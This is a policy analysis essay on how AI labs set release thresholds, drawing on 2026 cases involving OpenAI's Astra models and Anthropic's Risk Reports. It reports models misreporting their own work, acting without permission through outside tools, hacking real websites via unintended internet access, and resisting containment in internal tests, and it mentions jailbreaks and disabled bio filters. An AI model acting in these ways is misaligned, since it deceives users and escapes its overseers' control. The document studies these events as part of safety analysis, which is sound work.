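On the public record, OpenAI acted as a lab with a fixed standard would. In its three statements on Astra, it never cited a competitor's conduct as a reason to slow down or to resume, and it paused even though its main rival, Anthropic, did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

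But a lab that adjusts its threshold to its competitors might have done the same. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had judged Critical, and no public evidence showed that a rival had a less protected model at that level. Under the substitution argument, OpenAI would therefore have had little reason to loosen its threshold.

Waiting may also have set OpenAI back less against its competitors than it seems, because a careless release could have driven away staff it needed. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two others who had led safety or alignment work. Freedman also expected market pressure to influence how long such pauses last, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

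### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal the model had become worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

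Four weeks before, OpenAI had called the earlier Astra its most aligned model to date. Kaur's calculations assume that a lab tests the model it will release. This case shows that the assumption matters, because a clean record for one version can be poor evidence about the next, even within the same model family.

Jain's explanation used OpenAI's own earlier model as the baseline, not a competitor's. Having that model available also reduced the loss from waiting. Suppose it gives users 80% of the new model's benefit and causes none of the additional harm. In the running example, the loss from withholding a safe model then falls from 10 to 2, and the release threshold falls from 0.99% to 0.20%. A lab with a good model already on the market should therefore be stricter about replacing it, whatever its competitors do.

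Jain's reported reasons concern only the model's behaviour. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was probably short. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of what it lost during the delay.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports say about rivals

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover more than one release, including models that the company uses only internally. If the company relies on rivals' carelessness to justify a decision, it should state this in the reports.

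In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the marginal risk of its systems, with other developers' systems as the baseline. It also assessed what it called "absolute" risk, the total risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The term usually refers to the risk from one company's model, not from a hypothetical industry. Anthropic's version is still a useful test of a policy because a lab can't pass it merely by being a small part of a dangerous industry.

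For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gave the same rating on both measures, very low but not negligible, so its case didn't depend on the harm that competitors would cause anyway. It rested mainly on Anthropic's own safeguards. Anthropic had found no publicly known jailbreak that worked across many dangerous questions for more than six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix some that testers reported privately.

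Anthropic observed that such jailbreaks were publicly available for most other AI models, and it mentioned this to explain how dangerous its own models would be without classifiers. It could easily have made the substitution argument instead, that the classifiers were pointless because an attacker without access to Claude might well use one of those other models.

Anthropic did consider competitors in its case for continuing to build and release models. It wrote that its activities "pass a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping it in a position to do good. It wanted to make safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, advise governments with the credibility of a leading developer, and put extra effort into beneficial uses such as medical research. This argument relies on positional cost, but Anthropic did not quantify that cost and wrote that its position was not "something to be preserved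 at all costs".

Anthropic also acknowledged that releasing strong models may help less careful developers catch up. They can train on its models' answers, learn from leaks, or attract more investment because Anthropic has shown that AI is profitable. Anthropic wasn't sure whether faster progress would make the world more or less safe overall, but it called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its low ratings.

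The two effects can cancel out. In the running example without substitution, a positional cost of 10 raises the release threshold from 0.99% to 2.0%. If every release also did 10 units of harm by speeding up careless rivals, whether or not the model was safe, the threshold would fall back to 0.98%. A lab that counts what it loses by falling behind but not the harm it does by speeding up rivals will therefore set its threshold too high.

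#### Corrections in August

In its next full report, in August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz's long review describes assessments of both marginal and absolute risk and another favourable cost-benefit judgement. Nothing in the review suggests that Anthropic justified a high absolute risk by pointing to a low marginal one.

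Anthropic also corrected its February report. For almost a year, about 50,000 people who worked for outside contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models without the biological filters. Anthropic had checked that its filters worked the same way on several commercial platforms, but had not considered the contractors' platform a source of risk. It changed the February rating from very low to low and now thinks similar undiscovered problems are more likely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A release threshold is unreliable if the risk estimate compared with it is unreliable, and this estimate had left out these users.

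Outside reviewers had already found a smaller error in February's section on automated research. METR (2026) pointed out in May that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one in a staff survey it used as evidence. METR also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Both criticisms came after the models were in use.

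One discovery did depend on a competitor. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when an accident at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. The accident improved Anthropic's estimate of its own risks, which is a good reason to pay attention to rivals regardless of one's view on release thresholds.

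The August report also disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, which Anthropic used heavily internally and had no plans to release. In a test based on problems Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 identified the cause of 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. Mowshowitz thinks it might also be too specialised, too dangerous, or too helpful to competitors if released. These explanations imply very different release thresholds, and outsiders can't tell which is right.

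### Whether a lab has invoked a competitor clause

No lab cited a competitor clause when it publicly explained these decisions. This is unsurprising, because a lab would need such a clause only to excuse taking fewer precautions, and in all four cases the lab added safeguards, restricted access, or delayed or cancelled a release.

A company may have used such a clause without saying so publicly. How strongly its silence counts as evidence against this depends on what it promised to disclose. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has relied on its clause. If there was a 90% chance it would have announced this, its silence lowers the estimate to 2.4%. If there was only a 10% chance, the estimate is still 18%.

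OpenAI is closer to the first case because it promised to publicly acknowledge any use of its clause. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made no such promise in their clauses, so their silence is weak evidence of whether they have used them.

### Concerns among employees

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

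Some also discussed keeping future models for internal use only. A lab would then lose less by waiting to release a model, because the model could still speed up its research. A lab might therefore withhold a model from the public, losing little while gaining on its rivals. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could delay releases.

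These accounts show that opinion inside a lab can be much more divided than an official announcement suggests. The employees were talking about newer models, so their accounts don't show that the earlier statements about Astra or Mythos Preview were false. Anonymous sources may also not be typical, since the most worried employees have the strongest reason to speak to a journalist.

### How much published reasons can prove

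A lab has several reasons not to mention its competitors. If it says it released a model because a rival was about to, it sounds reckless, and customers or courts may hold this against it later. If it says it delayed a release because a rival had also agreed to wait, it may face an antitrust claim. Safety is a much easier reason to give for a delay. Labs can therefore be expected to stay silent about competitors whether they ignore them or watch them closely.

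Timing is somewhat better evidence, but it can also mislead. Most of the assessment in Anthropic's August report probably had nothing to do with OpenAI's Astra, because the report covered events only up to 15 July. But the report appeared one week after OpenAI's first announcement about Astra, so readers could easily see it as a refusal to slow down when a rival did.

The well-documented cases are also a biased sample, because labs have a reason to publicise delaying a model for safety but no reason to publicise accepting weaker tests to meet a launch date. These cases are four cautious decisions by two companies, so they can't show how often the industry makes careless ones.

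A more informative case would be one in which a lab published its release threshold and test results, and a rival then released a comparable model with weaker safeguards before the lab decided whether to release its own. Competitors probably had a lot of influence if the lab then loosened its threshold without new evidence about its own model, and probably had little if it kept the threshold. None of the four decisions allows this comparison, because neither company published a numerical threshold that outsiders could watch for changes.
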